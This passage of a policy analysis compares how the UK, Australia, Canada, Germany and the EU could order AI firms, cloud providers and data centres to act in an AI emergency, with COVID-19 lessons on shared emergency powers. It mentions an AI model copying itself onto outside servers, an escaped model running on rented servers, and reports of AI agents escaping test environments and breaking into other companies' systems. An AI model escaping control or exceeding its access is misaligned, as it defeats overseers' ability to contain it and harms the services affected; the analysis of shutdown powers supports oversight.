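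If it is unclear which department should lead, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on which to choose and coordinates the response until one is confirmed. In a crisis that affects the whole system of government, it takes a leadership role. Australia's NEMA has a similar default role, but the Cabinet Office has the advantage of housing the government's AI testers. The Cabinet Office would probably lead from the first hour.

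Planning for such an emergency has only just begun. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 12 October that the government was developing plans for responding when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, cause serious harm. Narayan named the National Cyber Security Centre, DCMS and the AI Security Institute as partners, but did not mention the devolved governments as part of this work, although they would run the hospitals in three of the four nations. Ministers were also considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords.

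The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, warned that a major incident with AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle. That is a good reason to involve the devolved governments while the plans are still drafts, because they would have little time to study a finished plan during an incident.

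An AI emergency might also start as something already on the government's list of risks, the National Risk Register, which is the public version of a classified assessment. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the register gained new or revised entries in 2026 on digital resilience failure, disruption to data infrastructure and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each risk has a lead department, so, as in Australia, who led could depend on how officials classified the emergency in the first hour.

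### How devolved ministers join COBR

For the most serious crises, the UK government activates COBR, the central crisis committee, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms where it meets. The chair is the prime minister, the lead department's secretary of state or a Cabinet Office minister, depending on the crisis. Teams of officials collect information for the committee, prepare policy and prevent delays in decisions. A scientific advisory group may also support it.

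Devolved ministers attend the UK government's emergency meetings by invitation. In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the government invite them as standard practice to meetings on whole-system emergencies that could affect the entire country. In its March 2026 reply, the UK Government (2026) agreed to invite them "where relevant", but left each decision to the person chairing the meeting.

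The difference could matter in an AI emergency, because it may not be obvious at first how far the emergency reaches. If a developer in London reported that a model had copied itself onto outside servers, the first meeting might look like a security briefing with no devolved business, and the chair could reasonably limit it to a few people with clearance. By the second meeting, hospitals in Dundee might be losing their records, and Scottish ministers would only then learn of a danger that UK ministers had discussed the night before. Inviting everyone from the start would reduce that risk, but it would make the meeting larger and a leak more likely.

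Some connections between the governments do not depend on the chair. The chief scientific advisers of the devolved governments are now invited to observe the scientific advisory group from the start of an emergency. The governments have also set up a Four Nations Ministerial Group on resilience, which has held its first meeting. In a long crisis, the UK government plans to replace COBR with a central taskforce that includes devolved liaison officers, an arrangement it tested in a national pandemic exercise in autumn 2025. The Inquiry wanted a four-nations body, attended by all the heads of government, to start work at the same point in a pandemic. The UK government promised to discuss and settle the details when that point came. This could work in a crisis that lasted weeks, but a body that still has to be designed would be of little use in the first two days.

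### What each devolved government would run

The Scottish Government would activate its Resilience Room, which coordinates its response to a major emergency. The government has its own guidance for responders, *Preparing Scotland*, and is developing a Scottish risk assessment. Scottish ministers control health and policing, so they could decide which hospitals to restore first, move patients and have the police protect the sites. They would depend on UK bodies to explain what the AI system was doing.

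In Wales, ministers and officials would work through four levels of crisis group, from bronze, where officials compile information, to platinum, where ministers take decisions. The Emergency Coordination Centre in Cardiff gathers reports from across Wales and passes them to London, so its staff could notice that several hospitals had failed at once. The Pan-Wales Response Plan coordinates organisations without creating a chain of command. A committee of senior officials and experts can advise on using existing law and consider asking the UK government for more powers. The Welsh Government could request emergency regulations but could not make them itself.

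Northern Ireland has a three-level system for emergencies. Local responders handle the smallest ones, and for larger ones the Executive can activate central crisis arrangements. A group of the most senior civil servants then directs the response, supported by an information hub that combines reports from every department. A parallel group of ministers meets only if ministers decide it is necessary. Officials can therefore start work quickly, which could help if the parties in the power-sharing Executive disagreed.

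Who carried out an attack would matter more in Northern Ireland than in the other nations, because it would determine who led the response. The Executive leads on emergencies that do not involve terrorism. The Northern Ireland Office, a UK department, would lead if the attackers were terrorists connected with Northern Ireland's own conflict, and the Home Office would lead if they were other terrorists. After an attack on Belfast's hospitals, it could therefore be unclear which of the three should lead until someone established who was responsible. Doctors and ambulance crews would answer to the devolved health system throughout.

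The Covid-19 Inquiry found that decision-making in Northern Ireland had been less effective than it should have been. It recommended considering whether the First minister and deputy First Minister should be able to direct other ministers jointly in an emergency, and how, if power-sharing had collapsed, officials would take decisions that normally need a minister. The UK Government left it to the Executive and the parties to act first. Until they do, an AI failure affecting several departments could require separate decisions from the ministers for health, justice and infrastructure, with nobody in Belfast able to overrule them quickly.

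### The review of the act

The Inquiry also asked the UK government to consider whether Part 2 could serve as a temporary framework until Parliament passes a law for the particular emergency. It asked the government to examine when ministers may use the act, whether to adjust the triple lock or time limits, and what guidance officials need. The recommendation covered civil emergencies in general, including pandemics. The government agreed to include it in a review it already had to complete by March 2027.

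A temporary framework would suit an AI emergency well because ministers could act on the first day and Parliament could write a more careful law once engineers understood the fault. But making Part 2 easier to use would also make it easier to override the devolved governments, which the present safeguards protect less than they protect Parliament. If ministers relaxed the triple lock or extended the 30 days, it would be fair to strengthen their duty to consult in return, perhaps by requiring them to consult within a day or two if urgency had prevented it beforehand.

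The Cabinet Office invited views on the act from 14 July to early October 2026. It asked whether the triple lock was still appropriate and how suitable the rules were for using emergency powers in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. It also asked about the definition of an emergency, the responders listed in the act, and whether Wales should have its own regulations under Part 1. It wrote the questions specific to each nation with that nation's government. None of the questions was specifically about AI.

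On the lead department model, it asked what had resulted from the lack of a statutory basis for national arrangements. A statutory duty alone would not give anyone the knowledge to stop an AI model, and fixing departments' roles in law could make the next reorganisation slower and more confusing. Parliament could avoid most of that problem by requiring the prime minister only to publish a list naming the lead department for every risk on the register, so that devolved officials know which one to call. The prime minister would have to update the list within weeks of any reorganisation.

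The House of Lords National Resilience Committee took evidence on the whole system and was more critical of it. Its report, *Are we ready?* (2026), came out on 16 November. The committee warned in an accompanying notice, *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), that the UK was seriously underprepared. It recommended a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, a chief resilience officer at the highest civil service rank, and a single national strategy under which national, regional and local plans work together and officials test them regularly.

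A dedicated minister would give the devolved governments one person to deal with, whichever department led on the hazard. The committee also wanted regional coordination centres to connect national decisions with local delivery. These centres could help spot a software fault that had hit several areas at once. The committee wanted local resilience forums to have a legal basis and stable funding too. The forums exist only in England and Wales, so giving them a legal basis would not change the arrangements in Scotland or Northern Ireland.

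The Cabinet Office has promised to respond to the call for views within 12 weeks of its closing, by the end of December 2026. Ministers could rewrite their guidance on Part 2 soon afterwards, but changing the triple lock, the time limits or the duty to consult would require a new Act of Parliament.

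## Who can order an AI company, cloud provider or data centre to act?

In all four countries, the central government has, or is seeking, power to give companies binding orders without first declaring an emergency. Most of these powers apply to operators of critical infrastructure, so a minister could more easily order an electricity company to disconnect an AI system than order the developer to withdraw it. The European Union, whose rules apply in Germany, has the clearest power over developers. Subnational governments can usually direct only the people, premises and public services in their own territory.

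| Law | Who orders whom | Main test | Highest penalty | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Home Affairs department, with its minister's approval, to those who own, run or manage critical assets | Serious risk to the country, and no other practical law | Two years in prison for disobeying an order to act | Only through their role in an Australian asset |
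| Canada: Bill C-8, as introduced | Cabinet to operators of federally regulated systems | Reasonable grounds to think the order necessary to protect the system | C$15 million administrative penalty, or prosecution | Not directly |
| Germany: BSI Act | Federal cyber agency to operators and telecoms companies | Need to prevent or remedy a security problem | Up to €10 million or 2% of turnover for serious breaches of security duties | Mostly through the firms that use or host the model |
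| EU: AI Act | European Commission to providers of general-purpose models | Breach of the rules, or serious concern about systemic risk | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes, if the model is on the EU market |
| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced | Secretary of State to regulated companies and bodies | Necessary for national security, and proportionate | £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Possibly, as "critical suppliers" |

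### Australia's government assistance powers

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 contains the most far-reaching of these powers over an operator's own computers. Parliament added "government assistance" measures in 2021 and widened them in 2024. The home affairs minister can approve their use when an incident affects a critical asset and there is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security. The minister must also be satisfied that no existing regulatory system offers a practical and effective response.

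The head of the Home Affairs department can then demand information from a company or order it to do something, such as isolate a server. An order to act is lawful only if the company is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident properly and the action is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. If the prime minister and the defence minister both agree, the department can also ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, to work on the company's systems directly. Each approval lasts no more than 20 days.

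Before 2024 all three measures required a cyber incident. The department can now demand information or order action after any kind of serious incident, so it could use these powers if a faulty model stopped a water plant, whether or not there had been an attack. Intervention by the Signals Directorate still requires a cyber incident.

The act has no separate category for AI developers. Cloud providers and data centres come under "data storage or processing" if they serve governments or handle important business data for other critical operators. A developer might be covered if its hosted product processed that data, or if it managed part of a hospital's systems. Selling the hospital access to a chatbot would probably not be enough. The act also excludes assets outside Australia. If the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal had broken into a hospital's systems instead, the Commonwealth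 could have ordered the hospital to cut its connection, but could only have asked OpenAI to stop the agent.

The Commonwealth can use these measures without a state's consent, including on state-run hospitals with intensive care units, although the constitution limits how far it may interfere with a state's ability to govern. Under an older power in the same act, the minister must consult the state's premier before ordering a company to reduce a security risk. Consulting the premier would be sensible with the newer measures too, because a hospital that disconnects its records may have to send patients elsewhere in the state.

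### Canada's list of federal systems

Canada's federal legislation follows the division of powers more closely. Bill C-8, which the government introduced in June 2025, combines changes to the Telecommunications Act with a new Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act. Its predecessor, Bill C-26, died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

Under the new act as introduced, cabinet could direct operators in six federal fields: telecommunications, banking, payment clearing, nuclear energy, federally regulated transport, and pipelines and power lines that cross provincial or national borders. Cabinet would need reasonable grounds to believe that the direction was necessary to protect a critical cyber system. This test is far easier to meet than the one in the Emergencies Act, because cabinet would not have to find the attacker or establish that a province could not cope. Cabinet could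 issue directions only after bringing the act into force and designating the operators.

Hospitals, waterworks and most local electricity companies are not on the list, because the provinces run or regulate them. If the same AI software failed in a bank and a hospital, Ottawa could order the bank to disconnect it, but the province would have to deal with the hospital. As introduced, the bill also forbids an operator to reveal that it has received a direction, except as needed to comply. This secrecy keeps attackers from learning what the defenders know. But unless federal officials told the province, the hospital could be left running software that the bank had already disconnected on government orders.

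The bill doesn't name AI developers or independent data centres, but its telecommunications half may still affect them in practice. As introduced, the bill let ministers ban telephone and internet companies from using a particular supplier's products and order them to stop serving a named person. An order to stop service could cut a data centre off from the network without being addressed to its owner. This would be a crude tool, since everyone else who relied on the data centre would also lose their connection.

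### Germany, and the powers held in Brussels

Germany divides the power to give such orders between federal agencies, the Länder and the EU. The BSI, the federal cyber agency, has had wider supervisory powers since December 2025, when a revised BSI Act brought the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive into German law. It can order important operators to take measures to prevent or remedy a security incident, and can make large telecommunications companies block or redirect harmful traffic. The interior ministry can forbid the use of certain critical components. The Federal Police will have their own powers over dangerous systems under the cyber defence law that parliament approved in November.

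NIS2 covers cloud providers and data centres, but normally only the EU country where a company has its main European establishment supervises it. For several large American cloud companies, that is Ireland or Luxembourg. The BSI could quickly order a German hospital operator to stop using a cloud service, but it might have to ask a foreign regulator to act against the cloud company.

The laws on AI agents also overlap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) lists the EU AI Act, NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act and the rules on data protection and financial resilience among those that may apply, depending on what the agent does, where it operates and who uses it. Several authorities would therefore have some power in an emergency, and each would need to find out what the others had already ordered.

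The AI Act gives the European Commission sole power to supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Providers of these models have had duties under the act since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

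The Commission can demand documents, test a model and require its provider to meet the act's obligations. If a test raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The act calls these orders "requests", but a provider that ignores one can be fined. They apply to any provider that offers its model in the EU, whether it is based in Berlin or California.

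These powers are the closest thing in any of the four countries to a legal route for withdrawing a foreign model. But lawmakers designed them for regulation, and it is unclear how quickly the Commission could use them in an emergency. Officials may first have to obtain documents, arrange access and evaluate the model. A provider might comply within hours if it expected to lose eventually, but it could also argue for weeks about whether the concern was substantiated.

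National authorities supervise most of the products built on these models. The German government has chosen the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, as the main authority. If a fault in a general-purpose model spread into German hospital software, German authorities could act against the software and ask the Commission to act against the model. The Länder would have no vote in the Commission's decision, but they carry out most supervision of medical devices and could use their police and disaster laws to close a data centre on their territory that endangered lives. The AI Act does not affect member states' responsibility for national security, so Germany could protect its own networks without waiting for the Commission.

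### The British bill and the "kill switch"

The UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025. It amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations, Britain's main cybersecurity rules for essential services, and extends them to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and "critical suppliers", whose failure could disrupt an essential service. Hogan Lovells' *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* describes it as the first major overhaul of such legislation in almost a decade. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. That status did not by itself allow ministers to direct them.

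Part 4 of the bill lets the Secretary of State give directions in the interests of national security, for example by telling a regulated company to remove equipment or disconnect a network. Because the test is national security, the power fits an attack by a foreign state better than a malfunctioning model. Ministers could still argue that a malfunction threatened national security if it had stopped enough hospitals or power stations.

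MPs worried about secret directions. In a letter of 19 February 2026, which a member read out in the committee debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the minister promised that the government would normally lay copies of directions before Parliament. Where national security ruled that out, MPs might read them in a private room, or ministers might brief individual opposition spokespeople. The wording left the choice to the government. Devolved ministers whose hospitals received a direction would also have a strong practical reason to see it, but the alternatives in the letter were for parliamentarians.

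The idea of adding a shutdown power to the bill came from outside government. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, proposed in 2025 that ministers have emergency powers over AI firms. The Labour MP Alex Sobel then put forward a new clause for the Commons' report stage. His amendment would have let ministers gain "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems that a data centre used or deployed. MPs passed the bill on 16 June without the clause.

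In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar clause, which newspapers called an AI "kill switch". ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reports that Clement-Jones wanted a "vital safety net" to stop a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure. He proposed it after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other companies' systems.

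The clause, printed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), set a demanding test. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- something had compromised the security or operation of at least one relevant network;
- an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise, whether or not it was acting autonomously;
- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

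A minister could have used the clause against a model that was attacking the power grid. The clause would usually not have covered large-scale deception or help with making a biological weapon, because neither has to involve compromising a network. It could have covered an escaped model running secretly on rented British servers once the model had compromised a network, since ministers could have shut down the data centre even if the model was not available to the public.

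The clause would also have required data centre operators and AI providers to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure channel to the minister and hold regular exercises. Before restarting, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. Breaking these rules could have meant up to two years in prison. The clause did not expressly make it a crime to disobey the shutdown order, although the detailed regulations could have done so. The clause would have let officials close premises or turn systems off if they reasonably believed that a company was breaking the rules or about to.

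Under Clement-Jones's clause, ministers would have had to explain each order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both houses. A company facing enforcement action could have asked the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation. Neither the clause nor its explanatory statement gave the devolved governments a say, even though a shutdown could have affected services they run.

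The government rejected the amendment in September, and there are good reasons to be cautious about such a power. Clark and colleagues explain that some data centres rent space to many customers, so closing one to stop a single AI system could also take down a hospital's records or a bank's payments. A network of emergency channels would attract attackers, who could do great damage with one convincing false order. The power would also have been slow to set up, because ministers would have had to write regulations before using it.

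The preparation was the most useful part of the proposal, and the government could require it without adopting the rest. A company that has practised isolating one model is less likely to have to switch off a whole building. Ministers appeared interested in a narrower power. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. They were also considering a ban on essential services buying from risky suppliers, according to *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026).

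### The government's own AI clause

In the statement of 12 October, Narayan also announced a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents and told Parliament that the UK could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their products. On 19 October, the government proposed an AI amendment to the bill.

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause's purpose as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a more critical opinion article in the online magazine UnHerd, says the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and make developers run tests, with sanctions for those that refused. Neither article mentions a power to shut a model down. Ministers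 could use inspections to learn much sooner what a model was doing, which might be more useful in a real emergency than an order based on a guess.

The clause could apply to foreign developers through the rules on critical suppliers. In Smith's example, a developer comes within the bill because an energy company or data centre uses its AI model. Since this link depends on an essential service in Britain using the model, a developer whose product was popular with the public but not used by essential services would be harder to bring in. Some peers had already tried to clarify, through an amendment, whether the bill's definition of a digital service covered generative AI models and agents.

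Smith also complained that the clause had arrived too late for proper scrutiny, and expected 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. MPs did get another chance on 24 November, when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments, but that stage gives them much less time than a committee that goes through a bill line by line. The bill then needed royal assent, the monarch's formal approval, to become law. Even after that, the AI powers would be incomplete, since the government planned further regulations and a consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper. For an AI developer, the regulations will probably matter more than the date of the act.

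### What the devolved governments could order

Scottish and Welsh ministers enforce the existing cybersecurity regulations for their health services. In Northern Ireland, the Department of Finance enforces them for health, water, energy and some transport. These authorities can demand improvements from the bodies they supervise, but only UK ministers can direct a company for national security. A UK minister could therefore use Part 4 to direct even a Scottish health board.

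Parts of the bill change the work of devolved regulators, so the consent convention would apply to those parts. The Northern Ireland Assembly had the UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes* (2025) on the bill by 21 November 2025, nine days after the bill's introduction, which suggests that the consent process there began early.

Clement-Jones also proposed an amendment transferring the functions of every designated regulator to one Office for Cyber Resilience. A single regulator would be easier for a cloud company to deal with in an emergency, and might notice sooner that one supplier's fault had reached several sectors. But the amendment included the devolved regulators, so Scottish ministers would have lost their role in securing hospitals' computers while remaining responsible for the hospitals.

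### Does a national order help if the model is abroad?

Critics of shutdown powers point out that most leading AI models come from American or Chinese companies and often run on servers abroad. If a developer refused a British order, British officials could not enter its data centre in Texas to enforce it. The problem is worse when a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone may have copied them and even a cooperative developer cannot recall the copies.

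This objection is strongest when a government is trying to stop an attacker. A criminal gang that runs a downloaded model on servers in a third country will ignore an order from Canberra or Berlin. Blocking the gang's known addresses would help for a while, but the gang could move to new ones. Only the country hosting the servers, or an outside operation against them, could stop the model from running there.

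The objection is weaker when the danger comes from a product that people in the country use. Large developers have local customers, and often offices and bank accounts, so a heavy fine gives them a reason to obey. If one still refused, ministers could have internet companies block access, tell a domestic cloud provider to stop hosting the model, or order essential services to disconnect it. Even a model with public weights needs a computer to run on. A data centre operator could stop running a copy if it knew which customer had one, but operators often cannot see what their customers' software is doing.

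Organisations that use an AI system may be able to act fastest. In August 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that use AI agents to keep an emergency shutdown ready to "pull the plug", according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. A hospital with such a switch could act without finding the developer, proving who is to blame or waiting for a minister. A province or Land that runs hospitals could require the switch in the AI systems it buys, without new national powers.

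Disconnecting a model can also do harm. Smith points out that defenders need advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses as fast as attackers exploit them. In October, researchers used OpenAI's tools to discover a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. Cutting off a whole model could leave British security teams without a tool that attackers still had. Ministers would do better to restrict particular uses or customers, if the developer could isolate them quickly.

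Heavy regulation might make foreign companies reluctant to offer their models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The EU's higher figure is consistent with this argument because its rules are stricter, but companies may also delay releases for commercial reasons. A power that ministers could use only in a serious emergency would burden developers less than requiring approval for every model.

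Some companies want Britain to depend less on foreign technology. Mark Boost, the head of the British cloud provider Civo, told ITPro that a kill switch "only solves half the problem", because foreign governments and companies can already shut down British infrastructure. In a survey by Proton, a Swiss company that sells alternatives to American online services, 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services. Both companies would gain customers if Britain relied less on foreign providers, but Britain does depend on foreign technology. An American order to stop serving a foreign hospital could do as much damage as the faulty model that British ministers wanted to switch off.

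In June, MPs voted 255 to 77 against a proposal on reliance on foreign technology that included support for domestic products, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. More domestic data centres would put more equipment within reach of a British order, but would not give officials the knowledge to control an American model running in them. The developer's engineers would probably still be the best source of that knowledge.

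Whoever gives the order, someone has to know which services depend on the AI system. If a UK minister told a cloud company to stop hosting a model, the company might be able to comply within minutes, but a hospital ward in Cardiff that used the model to check drug doses would need staff to check them by hand. Welsh health service officials are more likely than the minister to know how many wards rely on the model and how long they could manage without it.

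## What did COVID-19 show about sharing emergency powers?

COVID-19 was the largest test so far of how Canada, Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom share emergency powers. Like most of the AI emergencies considered here, it had no single location, so a province or state could not count on its neighbours having help to spare. Subnational governments nevertheless kept control of most restrictions, largely because they already ran hospitals and public health. Germany's central government was the only one to take over a large part of setting restrictions, and it did so after more than a year.

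### Canada consults the premiers

On 9 April 2020 the Canadian government wrote to the provinces and territories about declaring a public welfare emergency, because the Emergencies Act requires it to consult them first. The Canadian Press (2020) reported that the prime minister's office called the letter a procedural step.

The 13 premiers discussed the letter among themselves before a call with Prime Minister Justin Trudeau that evening. Provincial officials told CHEK News that the premiers' reactions ranged from deep frustration to indifference, but CTV News' *Majority of premiers oppose using Emergencies Act after PM consults* reported little debate on the call. Taylor (2020), in *Saskatchewan premier doesn’t see need for Emergencies Act in COVID-19 fight*, reported that New Brunswick's premier, Blaine Higgs, had favoured the act as a way to "unify our approach as a nation", while Ontario's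 Doug Ford wanted provinces to be free to act alone. In their written reply, quoted in CTV News' *'Neither necessary nor advisable'*, the premiers said they had identified no current issues that required the act.

Trudeau agreed the next day that the Emergencies Act was "not necessary at this time", but said he would consider it if other measures began to fail (Daily Hive, *The Emergencies Act is not necessary at this time*, 2020). His government never declared an emergency over the pandemic, although it declared one over the convoy protests two years later. In July 2020, Public Safety Canada's official note *Emergency Management Act and Emergencies Act* still cited the premiers' objection.

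The premiers overestimated what the provinces could manage alone. Within two weeks of the call, Quebec and Ontario had asked for soldiers to help in care homes, whose residents made up about four-fifths of Canada's reported deaths in the first wave. Ottawa sent the soldiers under the ordinary rules for requests, so the provinces got help without giving up control. An emergency declaration would probably have added little, because the homes lacked staff and Ottawa had no large reserve of nurses to send.

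### Australia's National Cabinet and the closed borders

Australia's leaders created a new body, National Cabinet, within a day. Prime Minister Scott Morrison and the heads of the eight state and territory governments agreed to form it on 13 March 2020, and at first it met several times a week. It had no legal powers, so its decisions took effect only when each government used its own laws to carry them out. A premier who disagreed could take a different course.

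The Commonwealth had strong powers of its own. Under the Biosecurity Act 2015, the Governor-General declared a human biosecurity emergency on 18 March, which let the health minister issue almost any direction needed to control the disease. The minister used this power mainly at the international border, for example to stop Australians travelling abroad. The states decided on lockdowns and schools.

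Australian states also closed their borders to each other without a decision from National Cabinet. Tasmania began to quarantine arrivals in March, and Western Australia shut out most other Australians from 5 April. In September, all the states and territories except Western Australia, which declined to join, agreed to work on a plan for reopening by Christmas.

The mining businessman Clive Palmer challenged Western Australia's border closure under a section of the constitution that protects free movement between states. The Commonwealth at first supported the challenge, then withdrew in August 2020 after a public backlash. In November the High Court upheld the closure, and the state kept its border restrictions until March 2022. The Commonwealth therefore had no legal way to reopen the country, and it also lacked the votes in National Cabinet to do so.

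A federal inquiry into Australia's COVID-19 response, which reported in October 2024, found that National Cabinet had helped leaders act together early on but that their unity later weakened. It also found that the public had lost so much trust that it would probably not accept many of the same measures again. The government had told the inquiry not to examine actions that states took on their own, so its report is of limited use for judging the state border closures.

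### Germany's emergency brake

For the first year of the pandemic, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the premiers of Germany's 16 Länder (states) agreed on a common approach in video meetings, and each Land then made its own rules under a federal infection law. The agreements were political, so Länder could and did depart from them. On 3 March 2021 the leaders agreed on an "emergency brake" that would tighten restrictions wherever infections rose too high, but several Länder applied it loosely. Later that month the leaders agreed on an Easter shutdown, which Merkel had to cancel the next day with an apology.

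Merkel then turned to federal law. In a speech to the Bundestag on 16 April, she called a nationwide brake urgent and overdue (Bundesregierung, *Bulletin Nr. 53-1*, 2021). The law took effect on 23 April, ten days after her cabinet approved the bill but more than seven weeks after the leaders had agreed on the idea.

The brake worked automatically, so no minister or district official had to decide when it applied. If a city or district's seven-day total of new infections was above 100 per 100,000 people for three days in a row, the restrictions applied there from the second day afterwards. They included a curfew from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and a limit on private gatherings to one household plus one other person. The restrictions ended after five working days in a row below the threshold. The rule was uniform, but its effects varied from place to place.

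Supporters valued the change in who decided as much as the uniform rule. Berlin aktuell (2021), a newsletter that backed the law, welcomed that the Bundestag had replaced the premiers' conference as the most important decision-maker. In the first debate, members of the opposition FDP, Left and AfD attacked the restrictions as unreasonable, according to the Bundestag's *Heftiger Streit über neues Bevölkerungsschutzgesetz* (2021). All three parties voted against the bill and the Greens abstained, the trade magazine Taxi Times (2021) reported.

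The Bundesrat could delay the law but not veto it, because the bill did not need its consent. It met in special session on 22 April, its sixth of the pandemic (Bundesrat's *1003. Sitzung* (2021)), and let the law pass. Its president, Reiner Haseloff, who was also premier of Saxony-Anhalt, called the day a low point for German federalism.

The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complaints against the curfews and contact limits that November. Its headnotes in *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021) require pandemic measures to meet the general constitutional standards "in every respect". Its press release, *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions in the Fourth Act* (2021), explains why the brake met them. The Basic Law expressly lets the federation legislate on communicable diseases. Where the science was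 uncertain, lawmakers could act on a tenable reading of the available evidence. The brake also expired on 30 June and applied only where infections were high, which limited the harm to people's freedoms.

Having a federal power did not ensure that anyone would use it in time. When the court published its decision, some regions had passed 1,000 infections per 100,000 people in a week, ten times the old threshold, but politicians were avoiding another national lockdown during a change of government (Lex-Atlas: Covid-19, *Final decisions on the Federal Emergency Brake*, 2021). A commission of 14 members of parliament and 14 outside experts is still reviewing Germany's response and is due to report by the end of June 2027 (Bundestag, *Enquete-Kommission „Corona“*, 2025).

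### Four sets of rules in the United Kingdom

In the UK, how power was shared depended largely on which law was used. Health is devolved, so relying on public health law meant that each of the four governments would make its own rules. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act would have let UK ministers make one set of rules for the whole country.

Ministers considered Part 2 and rejected it on 2 March 2020. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the report by the inquiry's chair (Hallett, 2025), reproduces much of the official advice. A briefing for the prime minister, Boris Johnson, said Part 2 was intended for "no-notice" crises rather than a "rising tide" event such as a pandemic. The peak was thought to be about eight weeks away, which gave Parliament time to pass a bill, so a court might find that emergency regulations were not urgent. The briefing also warned that using such extreme powers for the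 first time would "signal lack of grip".

The UK Parliament had much less time for scrutiny than expected. It passed the Coronavirus Act in three sitting days, and ministers imposed the lockdown in England through regulations under a 1984 public health act. The new act gave Scotland and Northern Ireland similar powers to make regulations.

Johnson told the inquiry that he should have thought much harder about the legal basis, because different rules risked confusing the public. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, replied that a single set of rules could not have suited a virus that spread unevenly, and would have made each government less accountable to its own voters. Hallett did not decide between them, and asked only for a review of whether Part 2 could be used temporarily until new legislation was in place.

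Different rules in England and Wales caused confusion. At one point, passengers from London to Cardiff had to wear masks until Newport and could then take them off. But much of the confusion arose within a single nation. The UK government amended England's international travel rules 57 times, and police chiefs once received a new law 16 minutes before it took effect. Using Part 2 would not have prevented either problem.

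Cooperation between the governments also weakened after the first months. Devolved ministers often got less than a day's notice of COBR meetings, and from May 2020 the committee rarely met. When the Welsh first minister, Mark Drakeford, asked for a weekly call, UK ministers worried that it might become a "federalist trojan horse". English mayors had similar complaints. Andy Burnham, the current prime minister, who was mayor of Greater Manchester at the time, told the inquiry that the UK government had put a large testing site at Manchester Airport without asking local leaders about better locations.

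The choices of the UK's four governments are easiest to compare in autumn 2020. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures, cases grew more slowly and it avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Ministers in Wales waited 18 days after receiving advice to act. Ministers in Northern Ireland closed venues for four weeks, although advisers had wanted six, and England's restrictions were too weak. Separate powers therefore let Scotland do better but did not make the other governments follow its example.

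The inquiry's best-known figure comes from modelling, which estimated that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. The estimate depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved under an earlier lockdown, and some had already begun to stay at home. The UK's four governments locked down together, so the delay was a shared failure that differences between them cannot explain. The inquiry found that the devolved governments had relied too much on the UK government to lead.

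### Did decentralisation help or harm?

Comparative research gives some support to both central control and shared powers, but on speed it slightly favours central control. *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences* (Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit, 2022) modelled how soon European governments announced school closures, lockdowns and states of emergency in early 2020. More centralised countries acted faster. So did countries with less effective governments and less social trust, perhaps because the other countries were confident in their hospitals and became complacent. Announcing measures early also does not guarantee a good result.

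Regional rules can also undermine each other. Holtz and colleagues (2020), in *Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19*, combined American data on stay-at-home orders, phone movements and Facebook friendships. They found that when a third of the states most closely connected to a given state told people to stay at home, movement in that state fell about as much as it did under the state's own order. A state that issued an order therefore got less benefit from it when the states connected to it did not act.

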